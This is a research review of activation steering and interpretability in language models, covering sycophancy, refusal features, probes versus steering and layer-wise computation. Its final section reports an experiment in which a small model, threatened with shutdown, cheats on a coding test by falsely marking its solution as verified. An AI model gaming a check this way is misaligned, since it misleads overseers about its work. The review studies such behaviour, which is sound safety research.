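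This is the best evidence, though not conclusive, that steering can reduce caving without preventing a model from correcting its wrong answers. Random directions in the attention heads also moved the calculated correction rates by 6 to 8 points, so small differences are weak evidence. The benefit was smaller on other questions. On MMLU, steering lowered Llama's cave rate only from 63.9% to 58.8%, and a random direction lowered it to 61.9%.

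Results from larger models suggest the opposite. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user with how often they adopted one suggested by a reliable source, such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were right answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions but also only 27% of the reliable source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98% respectively. Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates, as did activation steering in two smaller open models.

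Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism in the open models. They set 1,000 weights to zero, choosing them only from examples in which the model gave in to a user. The models then caved less, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed largely intact. However, accepting a correct suggestion is easier than finding the right answer after "Are you sure?", so these results concern trust in what others say more than self-correction.

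### Different kinds of agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions for agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in early layers (cosine about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25. Averaged across layers, steering towards agreement with false claims changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points and each of the other two behaviours by at most 1.0.

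That result is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems, because the model already agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones before steering. A push towards agreement in general could have passed the same test, since it would have raised agreement with false claims while agreement with true ones had almost no room to rise. The team's experiment on TruthfulQA is more informative, because the model agreed with misinformation about half the time before steering. In that experiment, the direction for false claims changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour.

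Perpendicular directions don't prove that the two kinds of agreement have separate mechanisms either. Suppose that activations contain a component g for agreement and a component t for the truth of the user's claim, and that the two are perpendicular and equally long. Agreement with true claims would then differ from the other cases roughly along g + t, and agreement with false claims along g − t. The dot product of these is

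(g + t) · (g − t) = g · g − t · t = 0

so the directions are perpendicular even though both contain the same agreement component.

Steering with a direction computed without separating sycophantic agreement from agreement with facts affects both. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave a compressed Llama-3-8B both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". On matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs are better, the model often agreed with whichever side the user took. Steering towards disagreement reduced this agreement by 89%, but also reduced agreement with established facts by 14%.

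Buchan argues that the gap can't come from different starting points, because the model agreed about 93% of the time with the opinions and 96% with the facts. But similar percentages can hide large differences in log-odds. A model that agrees in 20 trials out of 20 might have a true probability of agreeing of 99% or 99.999%, and steering that overturns the first could leave the second almost unchanged. The direction may therefore act equally on both kinds of agreement, and agreement with the facts may be harder to overturn only because it starts at higher log-odds.

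Whether different kinds of caving share a direction also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared caving on facts with caving on opinions. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the other in Gemma-3-12B (AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91), but much less well in Llama-3.1-8B (0.61 and 0.70).

### Control in both directions

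In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) claim two-way control in the sense that one setting can make a model either more or less sycophantic. They split each activation into a part that varies strongly within contrast pairs and the rest, then multiply the first by β² and the second by β. Raising β above 1 generally makes the model more likely to keep its own answer, and lowering it makes the model more likely to adopt the user's. On average, the method shifted behaviour by about 15 percentage points in each direction.

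The main tests measure whether the model gives the unbiased answer or the one the user suggests, but not whether it can still accept a correction when its own answer is wrong. Lee's layer-18 direction would also do well on a test of resistance to the user alone, even though it nearly eliminated corrections.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. The team found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a user's wrong opinion, stated with the question, changes which answer the model favours from about layer 19 of 32 onward. Patching in activations from runs without the opinion reduced sycophancy, and the reverse patch increased it. But the patch in Llama was at layer 32, where the activation already largely determines the output. The models had to reply with a single letter, and the user was always wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure corrections.

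### Do the results conflict?

Most of these results are compatible, because they concern different choices. A model can represent agreement with true and false claims differently and still have no direction that makes it keep only its right answers. Telling whether a user's claim is true may be easy when the model knows the answer, a condition Vennemeyer and colleagues set in their main experiments. But to correct its own mistake, the model has to find an answer it didn't give the first time.

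Genadi and colleagues' figures suggest that steering can reduce caving and leave correction largely intact, but in other studies both fell. The difference could come from the part of the model that Genadi and colleagues steered, the longer replies, the choice of models or noise in a small experiment. An experiment would separate these explanations if it steered the residual stream and the attention heads of the same model, used 1,024-token replies and reported both caving and correction rates. Until someone does this, a drop in caving alone is not good evidence that a model has become better at judging its own answers.

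## What do these directions reveal about the computation inside the model?

If a direction switches a behaviour, something in the residual stream at that layer affects the behaviour. Researchers need other experiments to find out how the model computed it and what later layers do with it. Some of these experiments suggest that a steering vector can work quite differently from the model's own computation.

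### Many components, one value

Every attention head and feed-forward network adds its output to the residual stream. Apart from what the token's starting vector contributes, the value along a direction d is therefore a sum:

value = (output of component 1 · d) + (output of component 2 · d) + …

In the worked example, runs that correct "1 + 1 = 3" have an average value of 5, and the midpoint between these runs and runs that leave the error is 2.5. Suppose five components contribute 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5 to the 5. Removing the largest contribution leaves 3.0, which is still above the midpoint, so the model would probably still correct the sum. Removing the direction takes the value to zero, so one direction can control a behaviour that no single component controls.

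The same applies to the components that read the residual stream. If a later component reads it through a weight vector r, adding αd changes what that component receives by

α × (r · d)

This affects every later component whose r is not perpendicular to d. One component might make "Wait" more likely, another might make the reply less likely to end, and a third might help compute the correct sum, but a steering experiment measures only their combined effect.

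A value of 5 would look the same whether it came from one component or five. This is why refusal can have a single control and still involve several components. It is also why the DeepSeek write-up had to separately measure the error-detection direction's effect through later layers.

### Tracing how later layers read a direction

In preliminary work from November 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly until the researchers added statements suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy then fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. Steering against a single refusal feature (a direction from a learned dictionary, like an SAE latent) raised accuracy to 93%.

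The steering result alone might suggest that the feature makes the model choose the wrong letter. The team found a less direct route through attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a query, computed at the current token, and a key, computed at the earlier one. The refusal feature affects the query and features for detected harm affect the keys. In simplified form, their joint effect on the score of the right answer is

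change in score = −w × refusal × harm

where w is a positive number that depends on the head. The lower score keeps the head from attending to the right answer. If the refusal feature is zero, the whole term disappears, however strongly the model represents the harm.

Most earlier work with activation patching had covered tasks with one-token answers, which are the easiest to trace, so *What Drives Representation Steering?* extended the method to whole steered responses.

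Directions that look alike can also have different effects because different components use them. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that two features can both be active on a prompt but connect to entirely different later features, so that only one affects the output. When the researchers gave a language model information about each feature's later connections, it became modestly better at predicting which feature would have a steering effect.

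### Activation plateaus

Small changes to a model's activations have very little effect on its output, and researchers call the range in which this holds an activation plateau. Superposition may explain this, because each active concept interferes a little with the others. The model has to suppress this interference without suppressing the concepts, so it should be more sensitive to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of directions.

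In June 2026, researchers tested this prediction in six open models. They rotated an activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how far they could go before the activation near the end of the model changed by more than a set amount. They then repeated the test with mixtures of two directions. The results fitted this formula for the edge of the plateau:

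(push along d₁ / limit for d₁)^p + (push along d₂ / limit for d₂)^p = 1

Each limit is the largest push the model tolerates along that direction alone. If p is 2, mixtures work as well as pure directions once the researchers adjust for these limits. If p is larger, a mixture must be longer to have the same effect, which means the two pure directions are special in the model's computation.

In Gemma 2 9B, differences in means for concepts such as gender, sentiment and language had an average p of 2.42, and SAE latents averaged 2.28. Random directions, principal components and differences between randomly paired activations averaged 2.03 to 2.05. The random pairs are the most useful control because their differences also come from real activations but share no concept. The result for differences in means also held in the other five models.

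The preference is small. With p at 2.42, the formula implies that an even mixture of two equally effective directions has to be only about 6% longer than a push along either one alone to have the same effect. A high p is also not enough to identify a concept, because when the researchers searched for directions with the highest p, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The evidence suggests that a difference in means is closer than an arbitrary direction to something the model uses, but it doesn't show what the model uses it for.

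### Does steering change the state or only the answer?

If a direction represents something the model computes with, changing its value should change the result of the next step. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using a task where they knew what result each edit should produce.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed this bit inside the model, for example from 1 to 0, but left the 1 that the model had already written in place. The next move either flips the bit or leaves it alone. A model that computes from the edited bit should write 1 after a move that flips it and 0 after a move that doesn't. An edit that only pushed the model towards answering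 "0" would produce 0 in both cases.

The team used two versions of the task, with rules from the quaternion and dihedral groups in mathematics. The model's next state followed from the edited bit in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the dihedral one, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the team kept the edit and changed the next move, the result usually changed to match. A Mistral model performed even better.

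The edit could use up to 16 directions, but one was enough for the quaternion task and two for the dihedral task. The later steps differed much more between the tasks. Cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect in the quaternion task, while no single component accounted for more than 24% in the dihedral task. A model can therefore hold a state in one or two directions and still use many components to update it.

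Shih and colleagues then steered the quaternion model with a function vector, an average of the outputs of attention heads that help a model perform a task from examples. This produced the target state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But the two edits changed the activation in quite different directions, with a cosine of about 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay within the 16 directions that held the state. Later layers might still convert the function vector into the same state, so this doesn't prove that the two edits work differently throughout the model.

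The team also tested ordinary language tasks, steering Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. If a steering vector recreates the model's normal activation for the task, copying that activation from a successful run should also work. Copying it only at the steered layer gave less than 2% of the gain from copying activations at that layer and all later ones. The steering vectors achieved 54% of this gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between activations in successful and unsuccessful runs. When scaled down to the size of that difference, they had very little effect.

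The team chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common the pattern is. The model in the hidden-bit task had also learned to write down its state, which may have made its internal representation of that state unusually clean. Even so, steering can reliably produce an answer without recreating the activation that normally leads to it.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test for refusal by asking steered models whether a request could cause harm. Researchers could test a correction direction by steering at "1 + 1 = 3" and then varying the next instruction. If the model now represents the sum as wrong, it should report one mistake when asked to count the mistakes, and give 4 when asked to double the result. If steering only adds "Wait" in both cases, the direction probably acts on the wording.

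### Layers that cancel part of what the previous layer added

A vector added at one layer may not reach later layers intact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), a cosine of this kind suggests that a layer is adding something new if it is zero, strengthening what is already there if it is positive, and erasing what is there if it is negative.

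The contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the later layer cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart did not oppose each other this way. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. It was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, where many steering experiments also take place.

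The team scaled one layer's contribution up and down to check that the next layer responds to it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and the opposition changed almost in proportion to the scaling. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added part of it back. This fits earlier findings that later components can compensate for ones that researchers remove.

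The cancellation is selective. Suppose a small change Δ makes the next layer respond with λΔ. What remains afterwards is

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

The change disappears when λ is −1 and grows by half when λ is 0.5. Patrawala and colleagues estimated λ for the strongest components of each layer's contribution and found that the values clustered around these two numbers. The next layer therefore removes some components and amplifies others.

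The team suggests that one layer adds components for several interpretations of a token and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add components for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove those that don't apply. The team did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, a direction found at one layer may partly represent an interpretation that the next layer removes. A probe could read that interpretation accurately even though it has little influence on the output.

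Cancellation might also help explain why steering vectors often need to be so large. The next layer's ability to oppose a contribution begins to weaken once the contribution exceeds about twice its normal size. But the team scaled the layers' own contributions and did not test steering vectors, so the connection is speculative. Steering along directions that the next layer doesn't cancel, as they propose, would be a good way to test it.

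### A model that returns to the topic

Steering can also fail after the model has started to write. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to do various things while steering it towards an unrelated subject. In one case, they asked it how to calculate probabilities and steered it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation of probability, although the steering was still on. The new answer still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

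The researchers set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. The model restarted its answer in only 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and improved on the first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Directions computed from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of improvement, 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on taking the directions from an SAE.

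A control experiment suggests that the model reacts to the off-topic text rather than to the interference with its activations. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an answer that began off topic, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The model therefore doesn't need any disturbance in its activations to notice that an answer has gone wrong. In the same experiment with steering on, it corrected itself in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those corrections succeeded, so steering seems to make correction harder.

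It is less clear why the model stays on topic afterwards. Once it has written some relevant text, more relevant text should become likelier. To measure this effect, the researchers kept the steering on and had the model continue either from its own correction or from an equally long piece of relevant text. Relative to a baseline with neither opening, the continuation improved 2.1 times as much after the model's own correction as after the other text. Recent relevant text therefore explains about half of the improvement, and the source of the rest is unknown.

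The researchers also looked for SAE latents that contribute to the restarts. They compared answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26 latents whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, a reduction of about a quarter, while first attempts were about as good as before. Setting random latents to zero did not lower the rate. On new questions, setting the 26 latents to zero reduced successful restarts by 30% to 45%.

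The latents contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happen without them. About half of the latents are more active on relevant text than on irrelevant text, so they don't form a clean off-topic detector. An instruction to stop and get back on track raised the restart rate much more, from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of self-correction made it restart more often but not more successfully, so producing the words that introduce a correction is easier than making the correction, as with "Wait" in reasoning models.

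### Hewitt's counterexamples

All of these experiments assume that a direction has a stable meaning. Hewitt trained vectors to violate that assumption, including the one mentioned in the first section, which steers a model towards four tasks at four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Under "intensity as scaling", a larger multiple of a vector should produce more of the same concept, but a larger multiple of this vector steers the model towards a different task.

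A second experiment contradicts "composition as addition", under which adding two vectors should combine their effects. Hewitt trained a separate vector for each of two tasks, and each vector worked by itself. Adding both steered the model towards a third task unrelated to either.

Such vectors are possible because the layers after the push are not linear. Suppose one unit in a feed-forward network responds only when the value along a direction is above 1, and promotes negative words. Another unit responds only above 3, when it cancels the first unit's output and promotes something else. A push of 2 then makes the text negative, while a push of 4 has a different effect. Training can produce vectors that use thousands of thresholds like these. This is only an illustration, as Hewitt's results don't depend on any particular mechanism.

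The objection that trained vectors are unnatural applies here too, as does Hewitt's reply that anyone who raises it should first define "natural". The results of Shih and colleagues strengthen this reply. If an intervention is natural when it resembles a change between ordinary runs, then a vector 77 times too long is unnatural, even though it comes from averages of the model's own outputs.

But the counterexamples don't show how common such cases are. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity without checking it. There is also evidence that ordinary directions can combine as the hypothesis predicts. In the plateau experiments, pushing Gemma 2 9B's activations along a difference-in-means direction for poverty made it write about poverty, and pushing along one for gender made it write about women. Pushing along both made it write about poor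 women. This is weak evidence about directions in general, because it comes from sample outputs for a single pair of directions.

Testing a behavioural switch at one strength gives little information about its effect at other strengths. The log-odds formula from the first section, for example, was accurate only for moderate pushes. Researchers who combine directions, such as one for correction and one for refusal, also need to test the combination, because two directions that work separately may not work together.

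### Neurons as steering vectors that the model controls

Feed-forward networks already do something that resembles steering. Each contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron calculates one number from the residual stream, its strength, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector:

feed-forward output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here a₁ is the strength of the first neuron and w₁ is its output vector. This is the same operation as adding a steering vector, except that the model sets the coefficient based on the context. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic's fellowship programme) therefore describes a neuron as a context-gated steering vector.

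Most researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that this problem shrinks if one looks at what a neuron adds instead of what activates it. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B responds to a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". The name doesn't appear in an automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron.

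To interpret the output vectors, they used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This suggests that a vector can mean much the same thing at layer 13 as at layer 20, which is useful for research on directions. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact.

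With this approach, researchers can break a direction's value down into the parts that individual neurons add. Neuron i contributes

aᵢ × (wᵢ · d)

so a neuron with a strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.4 would add 0.8 to the value along a correction direction. Ranking neurons by this number would show which of them push the model towards a correction at "1 + 1 = 3". Attention heads also write to the residual stream, so the list would be incomplete, and researchers would still have to explain why each neuron was active.

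Researchers disagree about how long such a list would be. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also argue that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that their figures for sparsity come from one model. In tests on 23 open models, larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token to keep its prediction error within 2.9% of normal, and the largest needed about 286,000.

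These numbers are compatible, because predicting text in general uses far more of a model than choosing between "is" and "are". Correcting an error probably uses an amount somewhere in between, since the model has to detect the mistake, interrupt itself and find a better answer. The neurons that make it more likely to write "Wait" may be few enough to list, even if finding the right answer involves too many to list.

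## Why can a behaviour be readable in the activations and still not be steerable?

A probe can detect a behaviour from information that the model never uses, so good detection doesn't guarantee control. This gap is most obvious when researchers try to correct wrong answers.

### Medical errors that steering did not fix

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B can answer but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. The model answered each of 10,178 questions ten times. If at least six of the answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". Nearly all the model's wrong answers followed long reasoning, so the label doesn't mean that too much reasoning caused the error.

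A linear probe on the last token of the response distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other error" would be right 66.7% of the time, so the probe adds little. It correctly classified 34% of overthinking errors and 90% of other errors. The paper's results section reports the average of these two rates, the balanced accuracy, as 62.3%, but the abstract gives it as 71.6%. Distinguishing overthinking errors from right answers was easier, with 81.5% accuracy.

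Liu then tried to correct errors on 1,273 new questions, using 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength. None reliably raised accuracy, and seven lowered it by a statistically significant amount.

Steering did change the answers. In the three settings that Liu examined most closely, 38% to 56% of them came out differently, though some would have changed anyway because Liu sampled the answers with a little randomness. Steering with a separate difference in means for each type of error corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled 17.4% of the right ones. The model started with 65.2% of its answers right, so the formula from the section on caving gives

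0.348 × 0.320 − 0.652 × 0.174 = 0.111 − 0.113 = −0.002

Steering introduced about as many errors as it corrected. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 percentage points, so this setting could still have a small benefit. But steering also failed to help in Qwen2.5 7B and on science and mathematics questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) points to similar gaps between detection and correction in work on hallucinations and clinical triage.

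### Does the direction overlap with what the task needs?

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with information the model needs to answer the question at all. To measure the overlap, Liu computed separate directions for overthinking, factual errors and logical errors, then averaged them to get a shared direction. Only about 12% of the overthinking direction's squared length lay outside the shared direction, so most of the overthinking direction reflects the general difference between right and wrong answers.

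Interventions support this. Adding the shared direction, which points towards right answers, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference on average, so the model's answers depend on something along the overthinking direction. Liu acknowledges that this direction could be a necessary part of right reasoning, in which case there is only one signal rather than two that overlap. Adding a fixed vector would be disruptive in either case.

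Liu also compares overthinking with refusal, which is easy to steer and whose direction has 99.9% of its squared length outside the shared direction. This comparison shows that refusal has little to do with medical errors, but not that having a separate direction makes a behaviour steerable. Liu computed the shared direction only from medical errors, and even a random direction would be almost entirely outside it. When Liu included refusal in the average, the share outside was 85% for refusal and 34% for overthinking.

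The timing of steering may matter as much as overlap. A probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4% at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The signal appears while the model reasons, but Liu took most of the steering directions from the last token, after the model had answered. Adding such a direction earlier may make the activations resemble those that follow a correct answer without producing the reasoning that leads to one.

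A fixed vector may also be too simple to steer the behaviour. Liu trained a small neural network to edit each activation according to its current value. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 errors and introducing 104 new ones. But accuracy without steering varied by 3.4 points between runs (64.0% to 67.4%), so the gain needs replication.

### Why the probe still helps a model abstain

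A system can use a probe to withhold answers that are probably wrong, even if it can't correct them. The probe only has to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, so the model doesn't need to use the direction the probe reads.

Liu trained a second probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on word probabilities. If the model had answered only the 60% of questions with the highest scores, its accuracy would have risen by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

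Other methods also give this information. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Agreement among ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.804, and choosing the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computation, so the probe is mainly useful where a model can answer only once.

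### Programs that steering can repair or break

Steering can sometimes correct a model's wrong answers. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* describes a direction for code correctness in two Qwen2.5-Coder models. Adding the direction raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 15.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 11.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting it lowered the share by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively. The gains are more informative than the losses because programs are easy to break.

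*The Confidence Manifold* reports a similar success with question answering. In Qwen2-7B, a correctness direction computed from 200 questions had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 others, while a random direction had an effect of −0.8. In five more models, the correctness direction's effect was at least 4 points larger than the controls'. A program is many tokens long, so output length alone can't explain why steering failed on the medical questions.

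According to the work on code, a direction that separates working programs from failing ones can be used for steering only if it is also geometrically coherent. A direction can separate two groups without being coherent. Suppose, for example, that all failing runs have the activation (0, 0), half of the working runs have (1, 5) and the other half have (1, −5). The difference in means is (1, 0). Every working run has a value of 1 along this direction and every failing run has a value of 0, so a probe would separate them perfectly. But adding the difference to a failing run gives (1, 0), which is far from every working run because the large changes in the second entry cancel out in the average.

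The best directions for detecting code errors may also differ from the best ones for correcting them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports separate sets of latents for the two purposes in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers selected the two sets by different criteria, though, so some difference was likely.

### Which behaviours can be steered reliably?

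Braun tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed a difference in means from 250 contrast pairs in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other prompts. The size of the average effect differed between sets. The effect also varied from prompt to prompt, so some prompts moved the wrong way, and the number that did differed between sets.

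Two measurements on the contrast pairs predicted these differences. One is d′, the separation between the two groups. The other is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's own difference and the final steering vector. In the invented example above, each working run's difference from a failing run has a cosine with (1, 0) of

1 / √(1² + 5²) = 0.20

In the six most steerable sets, the individual differences pointed in similar directions. In the six least steerable sets, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the steering vector.

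Braun also tried seven ways of writing the contrast pairs, with and without instructions, examples or a supplied answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of pair tended to be hard to steer with the others. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better prompts alone won't remove it.

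Braun's explanation is nonlinearity. A steering vector makes the same change to every activation, which can't work well if the behaviour requires different changes in different contexts. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because directional agreement would also be low if a set of questions mixed several behaviours. All the tests used one model and questions with two fixed answers. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that results varied between models.

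### Finding the layer that writes a wrong sign

Steering may fail because researchers don't know where in the model the error arises. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) tested this in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, using errors that occur at a single token. When a model calculates the determinant of a matrix or integrates by parts, it sometimes writes a minus where a plus belongs, then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong sign.

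The team replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and estimated which sign the model would write if its computation stopped at each layer. In five models, the preference for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of cases. The team then subtracted a "minus" direction at the late layers that contributed most.

On new cases, the strongest push changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama 3.3 70B's integrals, but only about 4% of those in Microsoft's Phi-4. Yet almost all of Phi-4's errors peaked in the last quarter, more consistently than the other models' errors did. Random directions of equal size changed 1 sign in 923.

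Phi-4 seems to resist for two reasons. About 15 layers contribute to the sign, so cancelling the output of a few leaves most of the signal in place. The model's preference is also extremely strong. In the determinant problems, the wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8 in log-odds, which means odds of

e^17.8 ≈ 54 million to 1

A push that lowered the lead by 10 would still leave odds of more than 2,000 to 1. The activation would change a lot, but the model would write the same sign.

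Agarwal and colleagues also argue that layers resist steering when they amplify whichever sign the model already favours, rather than always pushing towards minus. Their own data don't fit this well, because Llama, their clearest example of amplification, was one of the easiest models to steer.

Even where steering worked, it changed correct tokens as well as errors. In Llama's determinant problems, the push that changed 35% of the wrong minus signs also changed 131 of the 138 correct ones, but none of the 72 correct plus signs. The direction represents "minus" and doesn't distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones. A direction can therefore control the token where an error occurs and still be useless for correcting the error.

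### When a gain comes from the label

A similar problem can make steering look successful. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied a small Llama model that had to label conclusions as following from a statement or contradicting it. The model recognised that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice". But it also accepted that "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice", and it failed to recognise every contradiction in the test.

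Yuan and Vlachos made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation of failures from that of successes. When they steered only on the problems that contained contradictions, accuracy on those problems rose to 100%. But applying the same vector to types of problem that the model already solved reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector mostly made the model answer "contradiction", because the model had succeeded on problems with contradictions only when it gave that answer.

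The same test applies to other behaviours. For example, a direction that makes a model correct "1 + 1 = 3" should leave "1 + 1 = 2" unchanged. Testing on an unrelated task such as trivia wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model wouldn't use the label there.

Gao and colleagues found that their steering followed the letters of multiple-choice answers more than their meaning. They traced much of this effect to the token from which they took activations. They normally used the token just before the answer, when the model had already processed the options. When they instead used the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the tendency to follow the old letter fell by 98%.

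They also compared multiple-choice scores with free replies for three published directions in Llama 2. The hallucination direction had the intended effect on both. The refusal direction greatly increased the probability of the letter that stood for refusing, but didn't make free replies contain more refusal. The sycophancy direction made free replies more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score. Multiple-choice scores alone would have been misleading for two of the three directions.

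### Changing what a model says about itself

Steering can also change how a model describes itself without changing how it acts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models towards or away from risk. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, and behaviour with two games in which a player can keep going for a larger reward but may lose it. They counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions.

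The effect of a direction depended on its source. Directions derived from descriptions of a risk-taking person, or of a personality associated with risk, changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but behaviour in none of 40. Directions derived from the model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on questionnaire answers. They kept only 7% of their effect in a different game, so they probably represent something narrower than an attitude to risk, such as a tendency to turn over more cards.

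Directions derived from explicit instructions to take risks in a particular game seemed to affect both. But such instructions also encourage the model to choose larger numbers. With this and other superficial cues removed from the directions, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

Kocielnik and colleagues could also make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, by combining a direction for behaviour with a direction for self-report. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to check whether steering has changed how a model behaves.

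### A cheating probe that didn't stop cheating

A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that the same gap can affect safety measures. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, an independent researcher told the model that it had failed a coding test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. The model cheated in 26% of runs by changing a setting to falsely mark its solution as verified.

The researcher trained probes on the model's responses, then subtracted the probes' directions from the activations at every token while the model wrote new responses. One AI judge's scores showed no average change in cheating, and another's showed a drop of 9 points, mostly from one of the six comparisons. Other directions did change the behaviour. Pushing activations towards "calm and confident" raised cheating to 44%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 4%. A direction from stories about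 authorised and unauthorised actions could also move cheating both up and down in seven of nine conditions.

The researcher concludes that adding a direction works and suppressing a probe's direction doesn't. But the successful and unsuccessful tests also used different directions, and pushing against the authorisation direction did reduce cheating, so the result may depend on where the direction came from. A probe trained on finished responses may detect signs of cheating already under way, whereas the authorisation direction may affect how the model represents its situation.

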